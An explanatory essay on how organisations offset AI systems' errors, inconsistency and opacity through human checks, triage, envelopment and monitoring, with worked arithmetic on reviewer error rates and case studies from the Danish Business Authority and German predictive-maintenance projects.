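# Organising work to make up for the weaknesses of AI systems

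## What it means to offset an AI system's weaknesses through the organisation of work

An accounts office receives about a thousand supplier invoices a month. An AI system reads each one and fills in the payee, the amount and the due date. Most entries are right, but the system sometimes drops a digit or enters the delivery date as the due date. The office could wait for a better system, or keep this one and rearrange the work around it. A clerk would compare each entry with the invoice before the office pays, invoices from new suppliers would go straight to a person, and a named manager could switch the system off when errors pile up.

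A compensating practice is any task limit, role, check, routine or rule that an organisation adopts to offset a known weakness of an AI system without changing the system itself. In *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) writes that organisations can use only AI systems that have proven highly reliable, or they can also use less reliable ones that save effort, provided that people oversee them strictly and remain free to decide otherwise. Herrmann, a researcher at the University of Bochum's Institute of Work Science, describes the second option as a vision in which "social practices compensate for the weaknesses of AI and vice versa".

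This approach appeals to Herrmann partly because people who have to catch a machine's mistakes keep using and developing their knowledge and skills. That argument concerns the quality of jobs and would hold even if the staff caught very little, so only measurement can show whether the practices make the results more accurate.

For some jobs, it is right to be cautious and use only proven AI systems. But somebody has to prove that a system is reliable, and the usual way of scoring AI systems is a poor guide to that.

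### What still goes wrong in late 2026

AI systems have four weaknesses that matter here. They make errors, and they are inconsistent, so they can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. They fail outside the conditions they were built for. They are also opaque, which means that nobody can explain in usable terms why a system gave a particular output.

AI progress has been very uneven. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have contributed to a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but several still fail to count the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called such performance "jagged". Its examples, from February, were trouble with counting objects in a picture, spatial reasoning and recovering from a simple mistake during a long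 task. Nine months and many model releases later, counting remains a problem.

The mugs come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers in which 18 models answered 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants that change, for example, the names or the layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also computed a stricter score, the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers. On that score the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

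Small error rates compound. If a model was right 99% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 85% of the time. Real mistakes are less random. Averaged over the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. An organisation that runs the system twice and compares the answers may catch the inconsistent errors, but it will miss an answer that is wrong in the same way each time.

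These figures are a poor guide to how often a model errs in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. Working alone and without tools, human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. But people and models tended to make different mistakes. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, while people did best on the visual questions and worst on logic and rule-following, where the models rarely made mistakes. So a person can usefully check an AI that is more accurate than they are on average, as long as they are checking something people do well. That probably includes reading a figure off a scanned invoice, but it doesn't include redoing the AI's arithmetic in one's head.

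In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that had changed. These are small examples of failure outside familiar conditions. Unusual visual tasks produce far larger gaps. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, three people averaged 96.1% and the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the score is out of date, but it gives an idea of how far performance can fall when a task is unlike those a system handles well.

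An AI system's errors are easier to catch when it gives a sign of doubt. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by an independent benchmarking firm, measures something close to this with its "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial one or an admission that it did not know. The rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

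The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and 11% of the remaining 42% comes to about 5 wrong answers in every 100 questions. On the other 37 or so, it gave a partial answer or none. Somebody has to deal with those 37, but they are marked as unfinished, whereas a confident wrong answer looks like a right one. The rate does not fall steadily from one release to the next. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a drop from 92% to 51% when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. On the current version, that model's rate was 50%, and its successor's rose to 59%.

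Opacity is harder to measure. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration*, Sharon Parker, who directs a centre for work design at Curtin University, argues that "transparency alone is not sufficient and will become increasingly impossible". According to the article, even the designers of self-learning systems often cannot state the rules behind a decision. She recommends that organisations design for oversight and control instead of relying on information about how the algorithm works. Her prediction that transparency will become increasingly impossible is debatable, but her advice does not depend on it. The accounts clerk does not need to know why the system misread a digit, because the clerk can check the output against the invoice. Opacity does much more damage when there is nothing to check the output against, for instance when a system predicts an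 event that has not happened yet.

### From coal mining to joint optimisation

The problem of fitting work and machinery to each other is much older than AI. In *Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) studied the effects of introducing mechanised longwall mining, in which miners work a single long face of coal, in English mines. The older methods had relied on small groups that organised themselves. Mechanisation broke up these groups and the social ties on which both safety and output had depended. Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared mining methods at several levels of mechanisation in North West Durham. They trace the idea of treating each production unit as a "socio-technical system" to the earlier study.

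This research produced the principle of joint optimisation, which means choosing the technology and the organisation of work together, rather than fixing one and adapting the other to it, and judging them by their combined results. Design that follows this principle is called sociotechnical design. Herrmann lists technology, people's qualifications and organisational structures as the things to fit together, and adds that the fitting never ends because such systems are never complete.

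UNSW BusinessThink describes a failure in predictive policing that neither the algorithm nor the police caused alone. An algorithm forecast where crime would occur, police went there, and crime fell. The algorithm then rated the area as lower-risk, the patrols moved away, and crime returned. The developers did not understand how officers used the forecasts, and the officers did not realise that their patrols were changing the data. A more accurate forecast or more diligent officers would not necessarily have fixed this.

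Compensating practices are narrower than joint optimisation. An office that buys a system, discovers its errors and then tells a clerk to check everything has adopted a compensating practice without any joint optimisation. Herrmann warns against divisions of labour that leave people only marginal tasks, and clicking "approve" a thousand times a month comes close to that. He also points out that management's rules take effect only to the extent that people adopt them in everyday practice, where habits and shared expectations count for more than the written procedure. The manual may require the clerk to compare every entry with its invoice, but the clerk may eventually just glance at the totals. If the software records only the click, the result is silent approval, which is approval without comment that leaves no sign of how closely anyone examined the output.

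### The kinds of compensating practice

Most of the arrangements that organisations have tried fall under six headings, and the accounts office could use all of them at once.

- Limiting the task. The office gives the AI only printed invoices in one currency from suppliers it already knows. A thorough version of this, envelopment, restricts a system's surroundings, data, inputs, outputs and purposes so that it meets only what it can handle.
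- Checking. A person reviews an output before it takes effect (a human check) and may depart from it (an override). A second AI can do some of this work, but it may share the first one's blind spots. In one family of spatial questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, though they rarely failed the other three.
- Routing cases. Triage sorts cases by risk or confidence so that some get more human attention than others. Large invoices might go to a senior clerk while small repeat orders pass with a spot check.
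- Creating roles. Somebody who knows both the software and the suppliers becomes the person to whom colleagues bring odd cases.
- Assigning responsibility. The office decides in advance who answers for a wrong payment. That gives the person a motive to look closely, though it supplies neither the time nor the information to do so.
- Monitoring and stopping. Someone follows the error rate over weeks and has the authority to halt the system. If a big supplier changes the layout of its invoices, each misread entry may look like a one-off, and only the count reveals the pattern.

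Triage requires a way to tell risky cases from safe ones, and the system's own expressions of doubt may not be reliable for this. Kelly and colleagues found hedging in 39% of failed answers from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's and 7% of those from OpenAI's. They did not label the correct answers, so these figures don't show whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong. An office can more safely rely on features it can observe for itself, such as the size of the payment.

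Automation bias can affect every practice that ends with a person looking at an output. It is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take the absence of a warning as a sign that all is well, despite other available evidence. A clerk shows automation bias by approving an entry for 14,800 euros when the invoice displayed beside it is for 1,480. If the invoice was never on the screen, the mistake is not automation bias, because the clerk had no other evidence to go against, and the remedy is a better screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the ability to detect the relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring, and lists poorly designed interfaces and too little viewing time among the obstacles, along with shortcomings of attention, motivation and training. Experiments have measured how strong the bias is and what weakens it.

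People also err in the opposite direction. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes reviewers who trust the system too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate outputs. It also notes the irony that organisations often bring in AI to do better than human experts, then appoint those experts to supervise it.

### The arithmetic of a check

Because reviewers can fail in both directions, a check can add errors as well as remove them. Three quantities decide the balance. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and puts right, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The errors that slip past the reviewer make up e(1 − c) of all cases. The reviewer's own contribution is (1 − e)w. After the check, the error rate is therefore

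e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

and this is lower than e only if

ec > (1 − e)w.

In words, the errors that the reviewer removes must outnumber the ones that the reviewer introduces.

Suppose the AI gets 5% of the thousand invoices wrong and the clerk wrongly "corrects" 2% of the good entries. These numbers, like all those in the table, are illustrative. The AI alone makes 50 errors, and the clerk spoils 19 of the 950 correct entries. If the clerk catches 80% of the AI's errors, 10 get through, and the total number of errors falls to 29. If the clerk catches only 30%, 35 get through, the total is 54, and the office would have done better without the check. The check breaks even when the clerk catches 19 of the 50 errors, or 38%.

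| AI error rate (e) | Errors caught (c) | Errors by the AI alone | Errors missed | Correct entries spoiled | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 50 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 5% | 30% | 50 | 35 | 19 | 54 |
| 1% | 80% | 10 | 2 | about 20 | about 22 |
| 1% | 100% | 10 | 0 | about 20 | about 20 |

If the office then installs a better system with an error rate of 1% and keeps the same clerk, the AI makes 10 errors and the clerk spoils about 20 of the 990 correct entries. Even if the clerk caught every AI error, the office would end up with about twice as many errors as the AI makes alone. When w is 2%, no reviewer can improve on an AI whose error rate is below about 1.96%. At the new system's 1% error rate, a clerk who catches 80% of the errors would have to spoil fewer than 1 correct entry in 120 to reduce the total number of errors. An arrangement that worked well can therefore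 become harmful when the technology improves, even if nobody has become careless.

The formula counts all errors equally, but they often differ in seriousness. Paying a supplier ten times the right amount is worse than delaying a valid payment by two days. When e is 1% and c is 80%, the check removes 8 errors and adds about 20. It still reduces the total harm if each error removed would have done more than about two and a half times as much harm as each one added. The formula also leaves out the clerk's wages.

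Triage can leave fewer errors than a full review, with much less work. If the office with the 5% system can pick out 100 invoices that contain 40 of the 50 errors, the clerk reviews only those, catches 32 errors and spoils about one correct entry. The clerk misses eight errors and never sees another ten, so about 19 remain, compared with 29 when the clerk reviewed everything, and the office does a tenth of the reviewing. This gain depends entirely on the office being able to tell in advance where four fifths of the errors lie, which few offices could claim without having measured it.

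An organisation also cannot set c and w independently. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as a signal detection task, which is psychologists' term for telling a faint signal from noise. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious catches more errors but also overturns more good work, so c and w rise together. To raise c alone, the reviewer needs something that makes right and wrong outputs easier to tell apart.

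*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms for AI reviewers. Giving them a detailed record of the procedure behind each answer cut the share of errors they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised false alarms on correct work from 39% to 60%. Half of the items in that calculation were flawed, so over 1,000 items the detailed record prevents 7 misses and adds 105 false alarms. It is worthwhile only if a miss does about fifteen times as much harm as a false alarm. The balance would be worse in an office where 5% of the entries are wrong. At the same rates, even reviewers without the record would raise about 370 false alarms per 1,000 entries to catch 49 errors.

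The share of errors caught can also depend on the AI. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined people who check the matches proposed by face recognition software. When the software was set more strictly, it produced fewer false matches, but the reviewers became worse at spotting those that remained. A plausible reason is that a strict setting filters out the obvious mistakes and leaves pairs of faces that look alike. If other systems behave in the same way, the table's last two rows overstate the share of errors the reviewer catches, because c will tend to fall along with e. A catch rate that a manager measured on last year's system may therefore not hold for this year's.

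## Narrow tasks and caseworker checks at the Danish Business Authority

An office that only checks its AI system's output has to deal with whatever errors the system makes. If it also limits what reaches the system and what the system can do, fewer errors arise and the rest are easier to spot. The Danish Business Authority, which keeps Denmark's company register, has done both since it set up a machine-learning lab in 2017. The limits are a form of envelopment, an idea from robotics.

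### Envelopment, from factory floors to software

An industrial robot's envelope is the space its arm or tool can reach. Factories shade this space on their floor plans or mark it with stripes on the floor. Everyone stays out of it, so the robot does not need to be able to recognise people.

*Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2021) connects this practice with the principle of requisite variety, from Ashby's *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958). The principle is that a machine needs at least as many different responses as there are situations that call for different responses. An engineer whose robot has too few responses can add more, which is hard, or remove situations, which may only require painting a line. Ashby also related the principle to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much error a correction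 channel can remove. Human checks have a similar limit, since a reviewer who has no information beyond the machine's output has no basis for correcting it.

Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, applied the idea outside factories. A dishwasher, for example, is a robot whose envelope is a closed box. Floridi argued that driverless vehicles were getting better because their surroundings increasingly suited machines of limited ability, not because the machines had become intelligent. He also warned that people might have to adapt to surroundings made for machines.

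Floridi used envelopment to explain when machines succeed. Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, used it to judge when people should accept machines. Robbins argues that an opaque system can be acceptable if people know five other things about it and use that knowledge to limit the harm it can do.

- Boundaries are the situations that the system will meet. A robot vacuum cleaner works on one floor of a home, and its owner can look over that floor for obstacles.
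- Training data are the examples from which the system learned. Developers trained skin-cancer detectors mostly on pictures of fair skin, and the detectors do poorly on darker skin. A clinic that knows this can restrict their use.
- Inputs are the data that reach the system in use, and the ways in which they combine. A mole classifier receives one picture of a mole, whereas a driverless car combines many sensors in endless ways.
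- Outputs are the things that the system can do. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can only produce a legal move, whatever it receives.
- Function is the purpose that the system serves. Asatiani and colleagues read this as a limit on use: an organisation may rule out some purposes even if the system would serve them accurately.

One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It has one kind of input and two possible outputs, so people can work out in advance what might go wrong. A false alarm may send an ambulance unnecessarily. If the software misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins argues, the caller is no worse off than on a call without the software. This is doubtful because automation bias may make the operator listen less carefully when the software is running, and people cannot predict such behaviour from the system's inputs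 and outputs alone.

Robbins notes that an envelope may cost too much or be objectionable in itself, as closing roads to cyclists and pedestrians for driverless cars would be. An enveloped machine may also still do its job badly. The approach excludes general-purpose AI, because nobody can list everything that such a system might receive or do. Robbins thought this mattered little, since general AI did not seem close. Many offices now use language models that accept almost any text or image, so the limits have to come from the software and working arrangements around the model.

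### Who does what at the agency

The agency has about 700 employees. Its register holds roughly 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. Staff check what companies submit for mistakes and signs of fraud. Asatiani and colleagues studied eight machine-learning projects there. Between August 2018 and October 2020 they held 21 interviews with 14 people, including everyone in the machine-learning lab but only two caseworkers, both from company registration. One researcher also kept field diaries from September 2017 and spent about every other workday at the agency.

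Four groups share the work. Caseworkers, who know the documents and the law, usually propose the problem. The lab builds a prototype with their help and tries to prove that machine learning can solve the problem. A steering committee then decides whether to put the model into use. If the committee approves, outside contractors build and maintain the working version.

Caseworkers are also responsible for whether the model's outputs are correct, and they evaluate the model and help retrain it. This gives the people who know the subject real influence over the system. It also makes them responsible for a model they did not build and cannot inspect, which is reasonable only if they can tell when an output is wrong.

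### The signature detector, step by step

Founding a company in Denmark requires a signed document, and checking for the signature is dull work that takes a person a few seconds. The lab trained a neural network to do it. Staff had tagged about 6,000 documents by hand, and the lab tested the network on documents not used for training. The network computes three probabilities from each image: that the document has a physical signature, that it has a digital one, and that the signature is missing. Like other deep neural networks, it is opaque.

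An outside tester then gave the model a picture of a wooden toy animal, and the model classified it as a signed document. The error illustrates requisite variety: the network had only three possible answers, all of which presupposed a document, so it had no right answer for a picture of anything else. The agency put a filter in front of the model instead of extending the model to cover such pictures, and changed the workflow so that images are screened before anyone or anything assesses them for completeness.

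*Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020), an earlier article on the same agency, adds detail about the later steps. Together, the articles describe the following process.

1. The filter removes images that do not show a paper document.
2. The network computes its three probabilities.
3. The software marks the document as signed or unsigned.
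4. A caseworker looks at the documents that appear incomplete and at those on which the model's confidence is low.
5. If the signature is indeed missing, the caseworker rejects the document.

A founder who calls to ask why is told that the caseworker looked at the page and found no signature. As one data scientist told the researchers, nobody has to reply that "the neural network said it because of a variable 644". The caseworker's explanation is also the real reason, because the law requires a signature, and the founder can confirm on the same page that it is missing.

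The two articles differ in how much the caseworkers check. In the 2021 study, a caseworker verifies every decision that a customer-facing model suggests. In the 2020 article, caseworkers check apparent rejections and doubtful cases, while documents that appear to be signed move on to the next stage. The narrower check makes more economic sense. Looking for the signature is the whole task, so the detector would save caseworkers very little work if they still checked every page.

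But the narrower check can correct only documents wrongly flagged as unsigned, not unsigned ones that the network passes with high confidence. Suppose that 1,000 documents arrive, that 50 of them lack a signature, and that the network passes 5 of those 50 with high confidence. The caseworkers look at the other 45, along with any signed documents that the network has flagged by mistake. They correct the mistaken flags but never see the 5. The toy animal was an error of this kind. The network classified it as signed, so a check on rejections would have missed it unless the network's confidence happened to be low. The filter guards against such errors.

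This may still be a sensible way to spend their time, because a wrongful rejection holds up an honest founder, while a missed signature leaves a defect in the file that someone may find later. That depends on how many accepted documents are unsigned, which the agency could estimate by sampling. If a caseworker checked 300 randomly chosen accepted documents and found no unsigned ones, the agency could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 were unsigned. The check would take an afternoon, but neither article reports one.

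### Keeping control after launch

The agency also controls what its models learn. Some systems keep learning from live data, so they may give a different answer to the same document next month and can develop a bias that nobody chose. The lab instead trains each model on a fixed set of data and leaves it unchanged until the next retraining. In the meantime, the model goes out of date. One caseworker recalled a case from years earlier in which many bakeries had committed fraud. A model trained to look for bakeries would be of little use now, because those businesses have since switched to flowers or computers.

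Data scientists and caseworkers meet regularly to discuss the models' performance and new kinds of data, and they retrain the models together. A caseworker with no technical background said that training a model and seeing the results had made it much easier to understand. This could well improve caseworkers' checks, since someone who has seen a model fail has some idea where to look for later failures. The researchers did not test whether caseworkers caught more errors afterwards.

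Sometimes the lab can improve the inputs instead of the model. PassportEye, a ready-made program that reads identity documents, gave very bad results on the pictures people sent in, taken in any light and against any background. The program was sensitive to the angle of the picture, so the lab rotated the images before processing them, and the results became more reliable.

For some models, caseworkers can adjust the threshold above which a case is flagged. The lab suggests a value, and caseworkers can raise it to reduce false alarms or lower it to miss fewer cases. They are well placed to say how many false alarms they can handle, but poorly placed to judge the harm from a higher threshold, because they never see the cases it misses.

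Caseworkers can also mute a model altogether. In one instance they found a model's output useless and muted it, and the lab took the model down to retrain it. A team leader at the lab called the ability to mute models and move thresholds a major factor in getting staff to adopt them. That is plausible, but staff being willing to use a model is not evidence that it is accurate. Muting deals with failures that users notice, such as a flood of absurd flags, but if a model misses slightly more fraud every month without users noticing, they have no reason to mute it.

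All of this is easier because the models are small. The agency gives each one a single, well-defined job and connects them loosely, so that a fault in one has mostly local effects. The team leader compared this to feeding a dragon "one little biscuit at a time". Narrow jobs also make errors easier to interpret. When the signature detector fails, for example, it is clear which fact on which page is in doubt. Some errors still spread, though. If the detector passes an unsigned document, the document reaches the next stage marked as complete.

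### When a glance is not enough

Complex models such as neural networks often predict more accurately than simple ones such as decision trees, whose if-then steps a person can follow. An organisation that insists on explanations may therefore have to accept more errors. Asatiani and colleagues argue that envelopment does not remove this trade-off between accuracy and explainability but lets an organisation choose from a wider range of models without taking excessive risks.

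The argument is convincing for signatures, because the caseworker can look at the page, just as the accounts clerk can look at the invoice. It is harder to defend for the company registration model, which estimates the probability that a newly registered company is a vehicle for fraud, because nobody can see that by glancing at a form.

The agency recognised the difference and chose a more explainable model for this job. One of its data scientists said that explainable algorithms become more important as it gets harder for a caseworker to see the right answer. Similarly, the team leader said the lab uses neural networks only where the impact is low or where there is an objective way to tell that an output is false.

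The eight projects vary a good deal in this respect. The last column of the table is inferred from the inputs and outputs that Asatiani and colleagues list.

| Project | Output | Model | What a person could check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Whether a document is signed | Neural network | The page |
| ID Verification | Text from an identity document | PassportEye | The picture of the document |
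| Sector Code | Likely industry codes for a company | Neural network | The company's description of its activities |
| Auditor's Statement | Probability of violations in asset valuations | Random forest | The statement, given accounting expertise |
| Land and Buildings | Probability of violations of accounting policy | Random forest | The policy text, given accounting expertise |
| Company Registration | Probability of fraud | Gradient boosting | The findings of an investigation |
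| Bankruptcy | Probability of bankruptcy | Gradient boosting | Later events |
| Recommendation | Content for users of the web portal | Undecided at the time | What users find helpful |

Both neural networks produce outputs that a person can check against a document without special expertise, which fits the rule. The models lower down are only relatively explainable. Random forests and gradient boosting combine many decision trees, and hundreds of trees are much harder to follow than one. The 2021 study cites gradient boosting as a technique that makes a decision tree far more difficult to explain. The 2020 article treats the same technique as the explainable option because the alternative was a deep neural network.

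Caseworkers can get some sense from such a model of which factors mattered most. This may help them decide where to start an investigation, for example with an odd VAT report. They cannot use it to establish whether the company is fraudulent, because wrong predictions also come with a list of important factors.

The trade-off may also be smaller than the case for opaque models implies. According to the 2020 article, the agency has in most cases lost only a negligible amount of performance by choosing transparent models. For annual reports it also relies on about 160 explicit rules, for instance that assets and liabilities must match. Some of these rules block a report until the company corrects it, while others only trigger a warning that most people do it differently. Asatiani and colleagues themselves advise organisations to try hard to find an interpretable model first, because many problems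 have several solutions of nearly equal accuracy, and people can probably understand at least one of them. The case for an enveloped black box at the agency is therefore strongest for reading images, where a neural network does well and a person can easily see whether it is right.

The 2020 article sets three conditions for using an opaque system. Its opacity must pose minimal danger to people's wellbeing, the law must not require an explanation of how it works, and the organisation must be able to confine its effects and have people control its outputs. An opaque fraud score would have trouble meeting the third condition, since people cannot control an output they have no way to judge. Specialists can sometimes work out an explanation together, as maintenance engineers do with machine alarms. When they can't, the caseworker has to treat the score as a lead and gather separate evidence, which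 takes far longer than glancing at the score.

It is also difficult to measure how well such a model works. The data scientist who spoke about explanations also said that checking how many of the flagged companies really committed fraud would probably mean more work for the caseworkers. Even that check would reveal nothing about the companies the model had not flagged. If caseworkers mainly investigate companies the model flags, they will find fraud mainly among those companies, and the next set of training data may be skewed further towards companies like them. The police patrols that altered the crime figures created the same problem.

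### The human decision in court

If the agency forcibly dissolves a company, the company can take the agency to court. The lab's team leader told the researchers that the agency must then fully document why it made the decision. But because a human is always involved, he said, "it's only legally necessary to present that human's decision".

This is one employee's understanding of the law, and the study cites no ruling that supports it. European data protection rules make a similar distinction for individuals. The right that Robbins quotes from them concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so adding a person can take a decision outside its wording. This gives organisations a reason to include a person even if that person improves nothing.

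How much a court would miss depends on what the caseworker did. With an unsigned document, it would miss nothing, because the caseworker's reason is complete without the model. But in a fraud case, the model might flag a company, and a caseworker might then investigate and find false accounts. The false accounts may justify dissolving the company, but they do not explain why the agency investigated that company rather than another. If the model unfairly singled out certain kinds of owners, each decision might be well founded while the overall pattern was unjust, and a court that looked at one decision at a time would be unlikely to notice.

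It is worse if the caseworker finds little and relies on the score. The file then contains a human decision that was really based on the model's score, the kind of arrangement that critics of human oversight describe as legal cover. Public bodies have particular reason to avoid this. Roehl and Crompvoets point out in *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* that automated administrative decisions exercise public authority directly over citizens and firms, so how these decisions relate to the values of good administration matters all the more.

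The team leader wanted to go beyond the legal minimum, and said that the agency also wanted to be able to explain the decision support its staff receive. The agency could do this by recording the model's output and the caseworker's own evidence separately in each file, so that a judge could see whether the decision would stand without the model.

### Results and later accounts

Asatiani and colleagues call the agency's envelopment successful, but their 2021 study does not measure outcomes. It does not report error rates with and without the checks, the number of overrides, the time saved or a comparison with how the agency worked before. The success is that the agency put several systems into use under the limits described. The 2020 article says the efficiency gains outweigh the cost of human checking, but also gives no figures. The researchers say they could not examine long-term effects.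 They found no discussion of function envelopment, probably because the law already fixes what each system is for.

The research team was also close to the agency. A senior manager there helped arrange the early interviews, and the diaries come from Per Rådberg Nagbøl, a doctoral student whose project was jointly funded by the agency and his university. The IT University of Copenhagen lists 1,288,388 Danish kroner from the agency for that project. This closeness made the detailed description possible, but it makes the research a weak basis for judging how well the systems work. Penttinen, who co-wrote both articles, has since recommended envelopment to organisations in general in *How To Realize Efficiency From AI Without Compromising Control and Safety*. He bases the advice on those articles and a 2024 paper about data security.

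Later work with the agency has focused on models already in use. *X-RAI* (Nagbøl and Müller, 2020) presents a framework for quality assurance and evaluation of such models. Nagbøl's thesis, *Theoretical and practical approaches to the responsible management of artificial intelligence* (2022), identifies five challenges in evaluating them and proposes five design principles in response. *The Danish Business Authority's Approach to the Ongoing Evaluation of AI Systems* (Krancher, Nagbøl and Müller, 2025) describes how the agency keeps evaluating its systems because one that worked as intended at launch may drift, becoming less accurate or more biased as the world around it changes.

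Drift is a problem for envelopment. A factory can paint the stripes around a robot once, because the reach of the robot's arm stays the same. The agency's limits depend on what founders upload and how fraudsters behave, and both can change even if the model doesn't. Someone therefore has to keep checking that the limits are still right, including by reviewing cases that the system passes without a flag.

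## Explaining alarms as teamwork in industrial maintenance

Predictive maintenance uses sensor data to forecast equipment failures, so that staff can replace parts before they break but not much earlier than necessary. A maintenance worker who receives a warning can inspect the machine, whereas a caseworker who receives a fraud score has nothing close at hand to check it against. But inspection may not show whether the warning is right, because a part that will fail next week may look fine today. Herrmann studied predictive maintenance at two German companies, a car maker and a pump manufacturer, where people from different trades often had to work out together what a warning meant.

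### From a sensor reading to a repair

The car maker's chassis division employs about 1,500 people. Herrmann identified 77 challenges in introducing the warnings, using company documents and four in-depth interviews with a plant operator, a master craftsman, a systems specialist and a planner. *Intervening Interaction* (Herrmann and Nierhoff, 2018) appears to describe the same project. Before the project, the plant had no scheduled maintenance. When something broke, production stopped and the operator had to replace the part as fast as possible.

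The project team wrote hypotheses about which sensor readings come before a failure. For example, if the pressure in the coolant feed tube rises by more than 50%, the tube may have a kink. Parts of the workflow for handling warnings were still plans at the time of the interviews.

1. A reading crosses its threshold, and the software sends a warning to the plant operator.
2. The operator inspects the machine on site.
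3. If the operator cannot tell whether there is a real problem, and there is time, specialists discuss the warning at a meeting.
4. Staff repair the machine at once, prepare a later repair or reject the warning. To prepare, they may order the part, store it next to the machine and fit it at the weekend.
5. The operator documents the warning and the response, both as a guide to later warnings and as material for training a machine-learning system.
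6. If the warning was unfounded, or if a machine broke down without one, the operator and the specialists consider changing the threshold or the hypothesis behind it.

Staff therefore have to maintain the warnings as well as the plant. Herrmann and Nierhoff want them to ask whether the problem is real, the warning came at the right time, the estimate of the remaining time is sound and the software has assumed the right cause. For example, a correct warning about a failing tube can be useless if it arrives only ten minutes before the tube bursts.

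Missed faults are easier to notice here than at the Danish agency, because the machine breaks down if the software misses a failing part. Operators also watch the plant themselves, and in one version of the workflow they can start an investigation on suspicion alone. Correct warnings are harder to confirm, because staff who replace a part early usually can't tell whether it would have failed. A needless replacement may therefore go into the records as a correct warning.

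### The cost of false alarms

Early tests produced many false alarms (Herrmann gives no count), and each required an on-site inspection. Operators coped by collecting warnings and deciding which were urgent. This saved time but used up some of the advance notice that makes a warning valuable. Herrmann also saw a risk that operators would lose trust in the system. An operator who repeatedly finds nothing wrong has good reason to postpone the next inspection.

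Because failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones even if the software is fairly accurate. Suppose that 200 robots run for five days, which makes 1,000 robot-days, and that a fault is developing on 5 of those robot-days. If the software gives a warning on 4 of the 5 and on 2% of the other 995, operators receive about 24 warnings, of which 20 are false. At half an hour per inspection, they spend 12 hours a week on inspections, 10 of them on false alarms. A higher threshold might halve the false alarms but catch only 3 of the 5 faults. Operators would save five and a half hours, which is worthwhile only if the additional breakdown costs less than those hours of labour.

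A single threshold will also suit some machines badly. Herrmann and Nierhoff quote the remark that "every robot is its own robot", so a pressure rise that is normal on one may mean a kinked tube on another. Separate thresholds would help, but a single robot may fail too rarely for machine learning to learn the right threshold for it. Operators who know the individual machines can partly make up for this.

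Herrmann and Nierhoff suggest that a person try out a new threshold while the software checks whether it would still have triggered the past warnings that proved correct. This works well for a higher threshold, because it reveals the real faults that the change would hide. But a lower threshold would always pass the check, even if it added many false warnings, because it would still trigger all the old ones. To estimate how many false warnings it would add, staff would have to apply it to old readings that did not trigger a warning.

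The car maker's experience is weaker evidence about opaque AI than it might seem. Staff wrote the first rules by hand, and the project turned to machine learning only after this approach proved limited, so the false alarms in the early tests probably came from rules that anyone could read. Readable rules can still be inaccurate, but it is easier to see what to change in them.

### Working out why a pump looks unusual

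The pump manufacturer did have an opaque system. Its customer service team monitors pumps at customers' sites, using software with two kinds of alarm. One uses rules with thresholds taken from earlier malfunctions. The other uses machine learning to look for outliers, without training on labelled examples of faults. It can pick up problems that nobody has seen before, but it may also flag a pump that is behaving unusually for harmless reasons.

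When the system flags an outlier, data analysts look for the combination of readings that triggered the alarm. Service technicians, among them electricians and mechatronic engineers, then judge whether that combination points to a serious problem or a rare but normal event. They may also consult the engineers who develop the pumps. If the team understands the cause, it protects the customer's pump and adds a new rule to the rule-based software.

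Suppose the system flags a wastewater pump. The analysts find that the motor is drawing more current than usual although less water is flowing. The technicians suspect that rags have caught in the impeller, and an inspection confirms it. The team then writes a rule that triggers a warning whenever current is high and flow is low. The next time this happens, the software can display the rule along with the readings, so the technician knows to check the impeller.

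Herrmann concedes that this might look like unproductive extra work, since the AI had already found the outlier, but he says it makes the staff feel in control. A more tangible benefit is that nobody has to work out the same problem twice. But the rule covers only the pattern the team has understood, so the AI system has to keep running to catch everything else.

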